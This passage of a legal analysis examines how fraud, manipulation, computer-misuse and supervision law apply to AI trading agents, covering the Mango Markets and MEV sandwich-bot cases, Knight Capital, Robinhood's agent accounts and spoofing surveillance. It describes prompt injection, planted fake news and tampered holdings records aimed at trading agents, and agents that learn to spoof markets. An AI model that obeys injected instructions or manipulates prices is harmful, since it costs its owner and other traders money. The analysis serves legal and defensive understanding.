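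On the wire fraud charge, prosecutors had argued that by pressing the "borrow" button, Eisenberg implied that his collateral was valuable and that he would repay. The judge found no evidence that borrowing on Mango entailed an obligation to repay. The platform had no terms of service, and it measured the value of the collateral itself, so Eisenberg "didn't represent anything untrue." The ruling therefore leaves open whether someone can make a false representation to a protocol. The case would be different if the platform had prompted Eisenberg to state where his collateral came from and he had lied.

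DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes the appeal brief of December 22, 2025, in which prosecutors argue that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intent to repay and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and stay solvent. They also compare the protocol to the software a bank uses to approve loans and point out that people could pause it, as they did after the scheme.

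The comparison with a bank is fair in one respect. If a man sold a house back and forth between his own companies to inflate its price, and a bank's software approved a mortgage based on that price, most people would say he had told the bank something false. But a mortgage also includes a promise to repay, and the judge found no such promise on Mango. The user guide may be the best evidence against the defendant on this point. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

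The lack of terms helped Eisenberg much less with his purchases of MNGO elsewhere. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the court considered Mango's design relevant to conduct on Mango, but judged the alleged manipulation on other platforms by its impact on the broader market. A trader who bought MNGO on another exchange while its price was rising had never accepted Mango's design and may not have known Mango existed.

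### The trap for sandwich bots

The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain in April 2023. The bots made money by "sandwiching" other people's orders. If a customer is about to buy a token at $1.00 and will pay up to $1.10, a bot buys first and sells immediately after the customer's purchase raises the price.

This works only if the trades execute in the right order. Validators, the computers that take turns adding blocks of transactions to Ethereum, often outsource the ordering to specialists through software called MEV-Boost. A relay passes the proposed block from these specialists to the validator, but is supposed to keep the contents secret until the validator has signed the header, a summary of the block, so that the validator can't rearrange the trades for its own benefit.

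The brothers acquired 16 validators, according to the crypto news site ForkLog. When Ethereum selected one of them to add a block, they posted eight bait transactions that looked like purchases of thinly traded tokens, and the bots arranged to buy the tokens first. The brothers' validator then signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay revealed the block without checking those fields. The brothers replaced their purchases with sales, took the bots' money and left the bots with tokens that hardly anyone wanted. In one example from the trial, a bot paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

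Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related conspiracies, arguing that they had falsely presented themselves as an "honest validator." Blockworks reported that the defense called this nonsensical because validators are just code and can't pose as anything. But a person can lie through a program, just as he can through a forged invoice. It is harder to say what honesty requires of a validator. The think tank Coin Center told the court that prosecutors were trying to impose a "novel and alien code of conduct" on people who run validators.

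The jurors repeatedly asked for definitions of words such as "intentional" and "misleading". In November 2025, after about a month of trial, they deadlocked and the judge declared a mistrial. DL News reported that the jurors said they were under stress, with some in tears and many not sleeping.

At a hearing in March 2026, the defense argued that the bait transactions contained no promise about the order of trades in the block, and that Ethereum and MEV-Boost, like Mango, had no terms of service. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether Ethereum's automatic penalty for an invalid signature worked like a rule, and the defense lawyer called it merely a "disincentive." Prosecutors replied that MEV-Boost was designed, according to its specifications, to stop validators from modifying blocks, and that its developers had fixed the bug within 24 hours. The fix shows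 that the developers didn't want validators to modify blocks, but it isn't evidence that anyone made a false statement.

Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges on November 16, 2026. She held that the transactions themselves contained no misrepresentations and "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting ..." (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). So although the bait influenced the bots, it was not false. The two zeros in the header were false, but they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", according to Chowdhary (2026) in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*.

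Clarke's reasoning on the header treats a program as something a lie could influence. If the relay had checked the two fields and the brothers had forged convincing values, the forgery would have affected the relay's response, and the prosecution would have had a much stronger case. Fraud law may therefore give more protection to a program that checks what it receives than to one that checks nothing, which is an odd result.

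Her view of the bait is hard to reconcile with the spoofing cases. The brothers proposed purchases they planned to replace, much as a spoofer places bids he plans to cancel. Clarke's reference to a regulated market suggests one distinction. Traders on a futures exchange with rules against sham orders can reasonably assume that a bid is serious. Clarke described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". *Chanu* also doesn't bind her, because it came from a different appeals court than the one she works under.

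Prosecutors probably can't appeal this acquittal as they did Eisenberg's. Eisenberg's jury had found him guilty, so an appeals court could restore that verdict. The Peraire-Buenos' jury deadlocked, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) that the government cannot appeal a judge's acquittal after a deadlock. Clarke stressed that she was not deciding whether the conduct was moral or whether it violated laws that prosecutors hadn't charged.

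### Applying the distinctions to attacks on agents

The accused fared best when their trades contained no false statement, the venue had no rule against the trades, and the loss came from a weakness in a program that its owner could have fixed. The table compares the Timber Hill strategy with three attacks on a trading agent. The comparison is an interpretation of the cases, which don't settle every entry.

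| Act | What is false? | Would a rule of the venue usually forbid it? | Who faces a false price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a pricing program with real trades | Nothing explicit | Disputed | Anyone who trades at the program's quote |
| Spoofing an agent that reads the order book | The implied willingness to trade | Yes, on regulated exchanges | Everyone trading the asset |
| Publishing fake news for agents to read | The news | Yes, in regulated markets | Everyone, if enough readers act on it |
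| Planting hidden instructions | Perhaps an implied claim of authority | Often no specific rule | Possibly nobody but the agent's owner |

A person who spoofs an agent on a US futures exchange gains little by arguing that he fooled only a machine, because the anti-spoofing provision doesn't require deception. He also can't easily call it a private contest with one badly designed program, because the whole market can see his false bid. On a crypto platform without rules, prosecutors might have to prove fraud, and he would cite Clarke's ruling. The EU's crypto regulation, MiCA, narrows this gap. It bans manipulation of tokens that trade on a platform and applies an effects-based test similar to the one for shares.

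Fake news is the easiest of the three to prosecute, because a false statement is still false if only programs read it. The man behind the Emulex press release pleaded guilty to securities and wire fraud and received a prison sentence. If the intended readers were language-model agents, prosecutors could show that the lie was material by showing the same models the story again, much as Wang and Saxena did with real hoaxes.

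True news can be harder to classify as fraud. In 2008 a six-year-old story about United Airlines' bankruptcy resurfaced online as if it were new, and shares of the airline's parent company lost about three-quarters of their value before trading stopped. That was apparently an accident, but someone could deliberately mislead trading agents the same way. Rule 10b-5 also covers half-truths, statements that mislead by leaving something out, so removing the date from an old story would be legally risky even if every remaining word were accurate.

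A hidden instruction such as "buy this token" is neither true nor false, but prosecutors could argue that it falsely implies that somebody with authority over the account gave the order. That argument would fit the Bankrbot theft fairly well, because the service treated Grok's translated reply as a request from the wallet's owner. It fits less well if the text does not misrepresent its source and the agent follows any instruction it reads.

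Someone who lets an agent read public posts has not offered to let strangers control it. This distinguishes the attacker from Larsen and Veiby, who accepted Timber Hill's offer to trade at its quoted prices. The attacker might still compare himself to them, because they also took advantage of a program that did what its code allowed.

If the injected instruction makes the agent buy enough of a thinly traded asset to move its price, the attacker may also be liable for manipulation. US criminal law treats a person who willfully causes an act as if he had performed it himself, so the attacker could not avoid liability merely because the agent placed the orders. The reasoning about Eisenberg's purchases on other exchanges would help prosecutors, because other buyers pay the inflated price regardless of how the owner configured the agent.

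### Where computer-misuse law fits better

Liability under computer-misuse law depends on whether someone had permission to do what he did to a computer. Prosecutors need not prove that the price moved or, for most offenses, that anyone made a false statement. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access without authorization. It also prohibits knowingly sending information or a command and thereby intentionally causing unauthorized damage, including to the integrity of data. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorized acts intended to impair a program's operation or the reliability of data.

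These laws fit several of the attacks Yan and colleagues tested, such as altering an agent's record of its holdings, adding fake trades to its history or replacing its source of prices. An attacker who broke in to do any of this would commit an offense even if the agent made money. Manipulation law is a poor fit for such a case, because the agent's orders might be too small to affect anyone else.

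Prompt injection through a public post is a less certain case, because the attacker never logs in to the agent's computer and the agent fetches the text itself. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read part of the US statute narrowly, holding that a person who is allowed to obtain information doesn't exceed authorized access merely by having an improper purpose. The provision on damage seems to fit better, since it covers sending a command. But a court would have to accept that causing one bad trade impairs the agent's integrity, which is easier to argue if the instruction also leaves a false entry in its memory.

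Computer-misuse law is a poor substitute for fraud and manipulation law in cases of false orders and fake news. An exchange authorizes its members to send orders. A law that punished every input that misled a program could also cover Larsen and Veiby's purchases.

Prosecutors who charge an exploit as hacking may still face the argument that the code permitted it. Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears* reports that a man accused of hacking the crypto exchange Uranium Finance to steal $53 million told a Manhattan judge in July 2026 that he had done nothing malicious with its code. When the trial opened in September, the defense instead stressed that the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*.

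Platforms can weaken the "code allowed it" defense by publishing terms of use, which both Mango and MEV-Boost lacked. Terms are less useful against prompt injection, because a stranger who hides an instruction in a crypto token's name has probably never agreed to any terms set by the agent's owner. Prosecutors would then have to show that the law itself forbids what he did.

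## Who is liable when an agent moves the market

An attacker who deceives a trading agent may be anonymous or out of reach, and there is no attacker when an agent learns to spoof by itself. In either case, regulators and injured traders may turn to the agent's user, the firm that deployed it, the broker that carried its orders, the developer who built it, or the company that supplied its language model. US law can rarely punish any of them for manipulation unless somebody was at least reckless. But brokers and trading firms must also control and supervise trading, and a regulator can enforce those duties without proving that anyone meant to manipulate a price.

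### Knight Capital and the Market Access Rule

The leading precedent for these duties is the Knight Capital case, which involved no manipulation. On August 1, 2012, Knight, then one of the largest brokers in US shares, began sending orders to the New York Stock Exchange's new program for retail trades. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains that some of these orders triggered a known defect in Knight's router, the software that sends orders to exchanges. The router could no longer detect when an order had filled, so it kept sending more.

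The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traced the failure to an incomplete update. Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers, and the new orders switched on a disused function that was still on the eighth. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

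Over the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by over 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that Knight lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy.

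Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5. The rule dates from 2010 and applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. A legal alert on Mondaq explains that their controls must be "reasonably designed" to manage the financial, regulatory and other risks of that access. Among other things, a broker must:

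- block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit;
- block orders that appear to be erroneous or duplicates;
- block orders that break rules it can check in advance, and send trade reports to its surveillance staff immediately;
- keep the controls under its own direct and exclusive control, with narrow exceptions;
- review the controls every year and have its chief executive certify them.

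The SEC had to show that Knight's controls were inadequate, not that anyone there wanted to move prices, and this was fairly easy. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that the firm's risk monitor had no link to order entry, so orders continued after Knight had passed its own limits. The charges, listed in NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, covered capital limits, erroneous orders, reviews of the controls and short selling, but not manipulation.

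The Knight case suggests how a regulator could treat a firm whose agent floods the market after reading false data. In the TradeTrap experiment, false data about its holdings led one agent to build short positions averaging more than six times its capital. A functioning capital limit would have stopped it long before that. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* concludes more broadly that firms need controls to halt a system when the system itself behaves abnormally.

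The Knight precedent fits less well when an agent has learned to spoof. Each of its orders may be valid, affordable and of ordinary size, so the controls that Knight lacked might let all of them through. The SEC would have to rely on the rule's requirements for managing regulatory risk, under which it is much harder to say what controls are reasonable. The incentives also differ, because a spoofing agent makes money and its owner has a reason to leave it running. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so its fine equaled roughly 70 seconds of losses, and the losses themselves gave every other broker a reason to improve its controls.

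### Duties to supervise

Rule 3110 of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, requires member firms to supervise the people who work for them through a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. Those people include the staff who design, test and run a trading program, though the program itself isn't an employee. FINRA also requires those primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm to register. To prove a violation of Rule 3110, FINRA has to show only that the system of supervision was unreasonable.

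The SEC can also punish a broker for failing to supervise, but only if someone under the broker's supervision committed a violation. If an agent spoofs and no employee was reckless, there may be no such violation. FINRA's rule does not require one, so it is more useful against a firm whose agent learned to spoof unnoticed.

In the derivatives markets, CFTC Regulation 166.3 requires registered firms to "diligently supervise" how their officers, employees and agents handle accounts. "Agents" here almost certainly means people, but extending the word to software would change little, since the firm must already supervise the employees who run it. A larger gap is that a firm trading only its own money may not have to register.

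US derivatives law also makes a firm liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs, even if its managers did nothing wrong. If a trader knowingly leaves a spoofing agent running, and a court treats that as intent, the firm is liable along with the trader.

A firm's best defense against a supervision charge is a record of sensible testing and monitoring from before the problem began. The rules require reasonable systems, so one failure doesn't prove a violation. A firm that tested its agent for spoofing but narrowly missed a new variant would have a good defense, unlike one that never looked at its agent's cancellations.

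### European and British duties

The EU's duties for trading firms address learned manipulation more directly. Article 17 of MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective systems and risk controls. Firms must ensure that their systems do not contribute to a disorderly market and cannot be used for a purpose contrary to the market abuse rules.

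A technical standard called RTS 6 turns this into specific tasks. The firm must test an algorithm in an environment separate from live trading, both before using it and after any substantial update. It must then release the algorithm cautiously, with limits on, for example, the number of instruments and the size of orders. It must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, and it must assess its systems every year. If the firm hasn't done these tasks, a regulator can act without proving intent. The firm's best defense is that the requirements depend on the size and complexity of its business, so a small firm with a simple program can do less.

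RTS 6 also makes a firm fully responsible for its obligations even when it buys the software from a vendor. The standard doesn't specify whether a vendor's change to a hosted language model counts as a substantial update. A firm that ignored such changes would take a considerable legal risk, since it could hardly claim to have tested the agent it was using.

Retail customers have no duties under Article 17, which applies to investment firms. A firm that gives clients direct electronic access to an exchange remains responsible for their compliance, and its written agreement with them must reflect this. Ordinary online brokerage generally doesn't count as direct electronic access, because the customer can't control the exact fraction of a second at which an order enters the market. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer interviewed by Adoni, thinks the rules on algorithmic trading could still cover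 some retail agents, such as those that determine price, quantity or timing. Her reading is plausible but untested.

The UK kept similar duties in its own rules when it left the EU, and it has enforced them after a human error. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares created a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked much of it, but $1.4 billion of shares sold before the trader canceled the rest. In 2024 British regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million, without alleging that anyone had tried to manipulate the market.

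Britain also holds individual executives responsible. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can penalize a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where it happened, and that the manager failed to take the steps a person in the position could reasonably have been expected to take. A head of trading could defend herself by showing that she had asked how the agent might misbehave, received a credible answer and acted on it. Saying she did not understand the model would be a poor defense if she had approved its use.

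### Robinhood's accounts for outside agents

Responsibility is most divided in retail trading. The US broker Robinhood has the largest known service for retail trading agents, which it announced on May 27 (Robinhood, 2026). To connect an agent, the customer adds the address of Robinhood's MCP server to a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, logs in, and opens a dedicated account for the agent. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the customer's positions, balances and order history in every account, but can trade only in the dedicated one.

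In the early weeks of Robinhood's agent trading service, an agent could trade only shares and could not sell short. It could look up prices and simulate, place and cancel orders, according to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*. Placing and canceling orders are the basic actions of a spoof. Options trading followed shortly after the launch, and Robinhood confirmed on July 1 that crypto would be next, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

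*Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers had opened more than 150,000 of these accounts by late September. Agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. The daily total probably includes requests for data, since few customers would want 200 trades a day. Robinhood then began offering its own agents, which run on OpenAI or Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers.

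Robinhood tells customers that they are "ultimately responsible for the trades your AI agent places" and assume all the risk. Its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, adds that the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents. The page also says that customers review each trade before the agent places it unless they turn this setting off. Reviewing trades may prevent a foolish purchase, but a customer who approves bids one at a time might never notice that the agent keeps canceling its bids.

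Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, employees who tested the company's own agent before its release had to acknowledge that the agent's orders might amount to spoofing, layering or wash trading, and to accept full responsibility "regardless of whether you intended it". These are not the customer terms, but they show that Robinhood anticipated the problem. That could hurt the company in a later case, because a broker that has warned its own staff about spoofing by an agent can't easily call such spoofing unforeseeable.

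### Why a contract cannot bind regulators

Robinhood's terms are an agreement between the company and its customer, so they don't bind the SEC or the agent's counterparties. The Securities Exchange Act also voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules or the rules of a self-regulator such as FINRA. If Robinhood has a duty to supervise, its customers can't release it from that duty by accepting the terms.

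Lawyers writing on LexBlog read Robinhood's terms as suggesting that the user is responsible for any civil, regulatory or criminal violation by the agent. A customer may well have agreed to that, but a prosecutor who charged him with spoofing would still have to prove that he intended to cancel the orders, and the contract can't substitute for that proof.

The terms matter much more when the only question is who bears a loss. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent $250,000 when it should have sent a small tip, and concludes that users are responsible for such errors. A customer whose agent merely chose bad shares would struggle to recover anything from the broker. The claim would be stronger if the broker had ignored a spending limit the customer set, because then the broker's own system would have failed.

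### The user

An agent's orders are legally its user's, because software can't own an account or commit an offense. Sophie Gerber, who runs an Australian regulatory reporting company, told Adoni that if you give an agent permission, you are responsible for its actions "as though you did it yourself". This is right about whether the trades are valid and who must pay for them, but too broad for US manipulation law, which requires recklessness or intent.

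The best defense for a retail user is that he neither knew nor had any obvious reason to suspect what the agent was doing. Most beginners could say so truthfully. The defense would be less convincing from a professional trader who ran the same agent, or from a user who kept asking why his bids never filled but stopped once he saw the profit. Even under the effects-based rules of the EU and the UK, a regulator may be reluctant to fine someone who did not expect the agent to behave as it did.

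### The broker

The Market Access Rule requires brokers to control the orders that pass through their systems, including their customers' orders. In 2014 the broker Wedbush Securities paid $2.44 million after giving thousands of largely anonymous overseas traders access to US exchanges without adequate controls. Even if Robinhood doesn't control outside agents, as it says, it may still have to apply controls to the orders those agents send through it.

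Retail brokers often pass orders to a wholesale trading firm, which complicates liability. The Market Access Rule then applies to whichever firm puts an order on an exchange, but the retail broker must still supervise its own business and report suspicious activity. The wholesaler sees orders from many brokers but may not know which came from agents. The retail broker knows which did, but may see only part of what happens to the orders afterward.

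To hold a broker liable for the manipulation itself, the SEC would have to prove that the broker knowingly or recklessly gave substantial help to someone who broke the law. Lek Securities, a New York broker, settled such a case in 2019 over a customer that had layered orders for years. A broker's best defense is that it had reasonable controls and saw nothing to distinguish the customer from an honest one. According to Aristidou, blaming the AI does not excuse inadequate surveillance.

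The position changes somewhat when the broker supplies the agent. According to Roberts, Robinhood's view is that hosting an agent isn't financial advice and that acting on its suggestions is like asking the internet or a friend. The comparison is weak because Robinhood, unlike a friend, selects the models, connects them to market data and gives them the tools to place orders, and does so for 29 million people. If the agent's suggestions count as investment advice, someone may have to register as an adviser and act in the customer's interest. The lawyers on LexBlog think this could be the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool, and that the SEC may decide case by case.

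### Developers and the Thakkar case

Developers outside the brokerage industry usually have no duty to supervise anyone's trading. Their main legal risk is being charged with aiding and abetting a customer's violation. US prosecutors brought this charge against Jitesh Thakkar, whose company wrote custom software for Navinder Sarao. Sarao, who traded stock-index futures from London, pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

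One of the functions Thakkar's company wrote kept an order at the back of the queue. An order can lose its place if its owner changes it, so whenever another trader joined the queue, the function slightly changed the size of Sarao's order to move it behind the new one. The order stayed visible to everyone but was very unlikely to execute.

Prosecutors charged Thakkar in 2018 with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing. Sarao testified for the prosecution at the trial in Chicago in April 2019, but his testimony did not establish an agreement between the two men. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy before the jury deliberated. The jurors then deadlocked on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case later that month. The CFTC had also sued, and in 2020 it obtained a consent order in which Thakkar's company agreed to pay about $73,000, including the roughly $24,000 fee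 it had received for the software.

The function was unusually incriminating because it kept orders last in line, and few people who want to trade want that. The prosecution still failed, because aiding a crime requires intent to help commit it, and a programmer can build what a client asks for without knowing how the client will use it. The same argument is the best defense for anyone who sells a trading agent, and it is stronger for a product with thousands of honest users than for one written to a single trader's specifications.

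An agent that learns to spoof creates a further obstacle for prosecutors. Aiding and abetting requires a violation by someone else, and a user who never intended to cancel his orders hasn't violated the anti-spoofing provision, so there is no violation by him for the developer to have aided. An enforcer might instead argue that a developer who knew the agent would spoof, and sold it to unsuspecting customers, caused the violation himself. That theory is sensible, because otherwise the developer could escape liability by keeping his customers ignorant, but no court appears to have applied it to a trading agent.

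### Model providers

The company behind the language model is furthest from the trade. It may not know that a developer has built a trading agent on its model, and it rarely sees the market the agent trades in. To hold the company liable for aiding manipulation, an enforcer would have to prove that the company knew about it or, in an SEC case, was at least reckless. It is hard to imagine a conviction for supplying a general-purpose model when a jury would not convict a programmer who wrote a special function for a spoofer.

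Users and traders who lose money might sue for negligence or under product liability law, but both kinds of claim usually give little protection against purely financial losses. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, expressly covers software. However, it compensates for injury, property damage and lost data, not for trading losses.

The provider would be more exposed to liability if its own tests had shown the model manipulating simulated markets and it had then promoted the model for trading without a warning, or if it had adapted the model for a broker. Joseph Hall of Davis Polk expects the key question of the next decade to be which system produced an outcome and "who is responsible for putting that system into the market". By that standard, a provider would usually bear less responsibility than the developer and the broker, who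 decided that the model should trade.

### What US regulators have said

The most detailed public questions on these issues came on June 23, 2026, when Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats sent the SEC a list of 13 about agents in retail accounts. They asked what liability AI developers have when their agents trade for customers, when an agent or its developer would have to register, and whether using an outside agent relieves a broker of any of its duties. They also asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk of agents acting on manipulated information or prompt injections.

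The members wanted answers by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public response by August 13, and none appears to have emerged since, though the SEC may have replied privately. The question about brokers' duties should be the easiest to answer, because the Market Access Rule does not exempt orders generated by outside programs.

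In the December 2024 advisory mentioned earlier, staff from four CFTC divisions made clear that existing rules also apply when a registered firm uses a third party's AI (CFTC, 2024). A clearinghouse, for example, remains responsible for work it has outsourced. The staff said firms should assess the risks and update their controls.

The advisory is most useful against a firm that wants to blame its vendor. It creates no new obligations and represents only the staff's views. It leaves the question of intent open, and it doesn't mention spoofing or discuss the supervision rule. It also addresses only exchanges, brokers and other registered firms, which leaves out most model providers and ordinary customers.

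CFTC chairman Michael Selig returned to the subject at a public forum on October 28, 2026. He promised a "grounded" approach, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that he asked whether developers should register, who is responsible for an agent's actions, and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades. He left these questions open and announced no rule.

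### Three cases

Suppose a customer runs a developer's agent through a US broker, and the agent uses another company's language model. A trading firm that is a registered broker runs a copy of the agent for its own account.

In the first case, a fabricated report of a takeover leads the agent to buy 50,000 shares of a small company, and the price rises from $2.00 to $2.10. The purchases are genuine, and nobody on the agent's side has deceived anyone. The user is a victim of the person who wrote the report. A regulator would mainly ask whether the broker's limits should have blocked the order.

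In the second case, the agent has learned to post large bids, sell at the higher price and then cancel the bids, and nobody has noticed. A fraud charge would depend on what each person should obviously have seen, and a supervision charge would depend on what the broker and the trading firm did to detect this pattern.

In the third case, the agent places the same false bids after its user has typed "make as much money as you can, by any means". The prompt is evidence that the user didn't care how the agent made money, but it is not an instruction to spoof, and many people would type it without imagining anything illegal. Whether the user was reckless would depend on how much he knew about markets and what he did after seeing the first results. A broker that hosts the agent and stores its prompts has the same evidence.

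The table gives the probable results under US law. "Settled" means a rule or precedent clearly supports the entry, and "conjecture" means the entry is a prediction.

| Candidate | Deceived by fabricated news | Learned to spoof | Told to profit by any means |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Settled: no manipulation without scienter. He bears his own trading loss unless he can recover it from someone. | Settled: no spoofing violation without intent to cancel. Conjecture: liable for fraud if he ignored obvious warnings. | Conjecture: liable for fraud if he knew enough about markets to see the danger. |
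| Deploying firm | Settled: liable for missing controls, as Knight was. | Settled: must supervise the staff who run the agent. Conjecture: breaches that duty if it never tests for spoofing. | Settled: liable if an employee wrote the prompt in order to manipulate. Conjecture: liable if the prompt was only careless. |
| Broker | Settled: liable if it lacked reasonable limits on orders. | Settled: must have reasonable supervision. Conjecture: how many suspicious cancellations it may miss. | Settled: same duty to supervise. Conjecture: must act on a prompt it has stored. |
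| Agent developer | Conjecture: owes the user damages for leaving out a check on news, unless their contract excludes them. | Settled: no aiding if nobody committed a violation. Conjecture: directly liable if it knew the agent would spoof. | Settled: no aiding without knowledge or recklessness about a user's violation. |
| Model provider | Conjecture: almost certainly not liable. | Conjecture: liable only if it knew of the spoofing and promoted the model for trading. | Conjecture: not liable, unless it knew that the model responded to such prompts by manipulating. |

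European and British law would change the second and third columns most. Under the effects-based rule, both the user and the trading firm could have committed manipulation even if nobody was reckless. The firm would also have to explain why its testing under RTS 6 missed the false bids.

### Who compensates the other traders

Traders who lost money because an agent moved the price often can't successfully sue anyone. Section 9 of the Exchange Act allows US investors to sue anyone who willfully took part in manipulation, and Rule 10b-5 allows them to sue for fraud if they can prove scienter. In *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank* (1994), the Supreme Court held that private investors can't sue those who merely aided a securities fraud, so only the government could pursue a developer or broker for aiding one. The Commodity Exchange Act, by contrast, allows some private claims against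 people who willfully aid a violation.

Duties that don't require intent do little to help traders harmed by distorted prices. Courts have generally not let investors sue for violations of FINRA's rules, and the $12 million that Knight paid was a penalty rather than compensation. The stock exchange canceled Knight's trades in only six stocks. Most of the $460 million that Knight lost went to traders on the other side of its trades, many of whom did very well. The people harmed were those who bought or sold at the distorted prices for reasons of their own.

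Regulators can sometimes obtain compensation where private claims would fail. In 2017 the FCA used its power to order restitution for market abuse against the supermarket Tesco, which had overstated its expected profits. Tesco agreed to pay investors 24.5 pence for each share they had bought, net of sales, while the false figure was affecting the price. Germany's highest civil court, by contrast, held in 2011 that the ban on manipulation then in force gave investors no claim for damages.

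The Tesco payments used the standard measure of loss:

loss = number of shares × (price paid − price without the misconduct)

Someone who buys 1,000 shares at $2.10 in the first case above and still holds them when the price returns to $2.00 has lost $100. If he resold them at $2.10, he has lost nothing, and whoever sold to the agent at that price has gained. To recover the loss from someone on the agent's side, he would also have to separate the agent's effect on the price from that of the false report. If human readers of the report would have pushed the price to $2.06 anyway, the agent's purchases account for only $40 of his $100 loss.

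An expert could estimate the $2.06 by comparing the share with similar ones, or by rebuilding the order book and rerunning it without the agent's orders. Either method needs good records. Aristidou expects that the first issue in litigation may be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened, including which version of the agent acted and what its user had authorized. Rerunning the market also means guessing how other traders would have behaved, and each side's expert is likely to make the guess that favors that side.

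Causation is hardest to prove when many agents react to the same headline. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, 400 agents as a group clearly caused the 9.6 percent fall. But if they contributed equally, removing any one of them would have reduced the fall by only about 0.02 percentage points, so each owner could truthfully say that the crash would have happened without their agent.

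## How brokers, exchanges and regulators watch orders

Brokers, exchanges and regulators examine orders for signs of manipulation, but each has only part of the information. Suppose a US retail customer's agent repeats the spoof from the first section. It bids for 20,000 shares at $10.00, sells 1,000 shares at $10.02 when other programs raise their quotes, and cancels the bid.

### From the order to the enforcement case

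The broker first runs the pre-trade checks that the law requires. Its software confirms that the customer can pay $200,000, that the price is close to the market price and that the order isn't an accidental duplicate. The bid passes because its only problem is that it will be cancelled later.

The exchange then applies its own checks, which the false bid also passes. It rejects orders that are too large or too far from the current price, and it caps the number of messages a member firm can send each second. Many exchanges also offer to block self-matches. At the energy exchange EEX, a member can usually choose whether this cancels the incoming order, the waiting order, or both, according to the software company Trading Technologies (2026).

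The exchange may never see the sale that made the bid profitable, because US retail brokers usually send orders that can trade immediately to a wholesale firm, which often fills them itself. A bid that has to wait is more likely to reach an exchange.

Brokers and exchanges record every new order, change, cancellation and fill, with the time. Surveillance software searches these records, often after the market closes, and raises an alert when it finds a suspicious pattern. An analyst then replays the order book, checks the news and the customer's past trading, and decides whether to investigate further.

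An analyst can ask a human trader why he placed an order, but a customer who left the trading to an agent may not know why the agent placed one. The analyst would then need the agent's prompt and log, which the broker probably has only if it hosts the agent.

If the analyst is still suspicious, the firm reports the trading to a regulator, which can request other firms' records and eventually demand emails, code and testimony. This can take years. The SEC announced its case against Athena in 2014, five years after Athena manipulated closing prices. If a case involving a language-model agent took that long, the vendor would probably have withdrawn the model by then, and investigators might be unable to rerun it.

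| Stage | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's pre-trade check | The order and the customer's money and positions at that broker | What the customer will do next, and his accounts elsewhere |
| Exchange's limits | Every order on that exchange | Trades on other venues and, often, who the customer is |
| Recorded order stream | What happened, in order | Why it happened |
| Surveillance alert | Patterns that someone designed or trained the software to find | New schemes, and activity outside its data |
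| Human analyst | The customer's history, the news and any explanation he gives | Most of what he does at other firms |
| Report to a regulator | The firm's suspicions and supporting records | Trading that no firm found suspicious |
| Enforcement case | Code, prompts, messages and testimony | Anything that nobody kept |

### How software computes an alert

A simple spoofing alert compares what an account traded with what it canceled on the other side soon afterwards:

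R = C / F

F is the quantity the account bought or sold, and C is the quantity it was displaying on the opposite side at that moment and canceled within a set time. Exchanges and software vendors choose their own thresholds and usually keep them secret. Suppose the time limit is two seconds and the software raises an alert when R is above 5.

| Time | The agent's action |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | Bids for 20,000 shares at $10.00 |
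| 10:00:00.4 | Sells 1,000 shares at $10.02 |
| 10:00:00.9 | Cancels the bid |

R is 20,000 / 1,000, or 20, so the software raises an alert.

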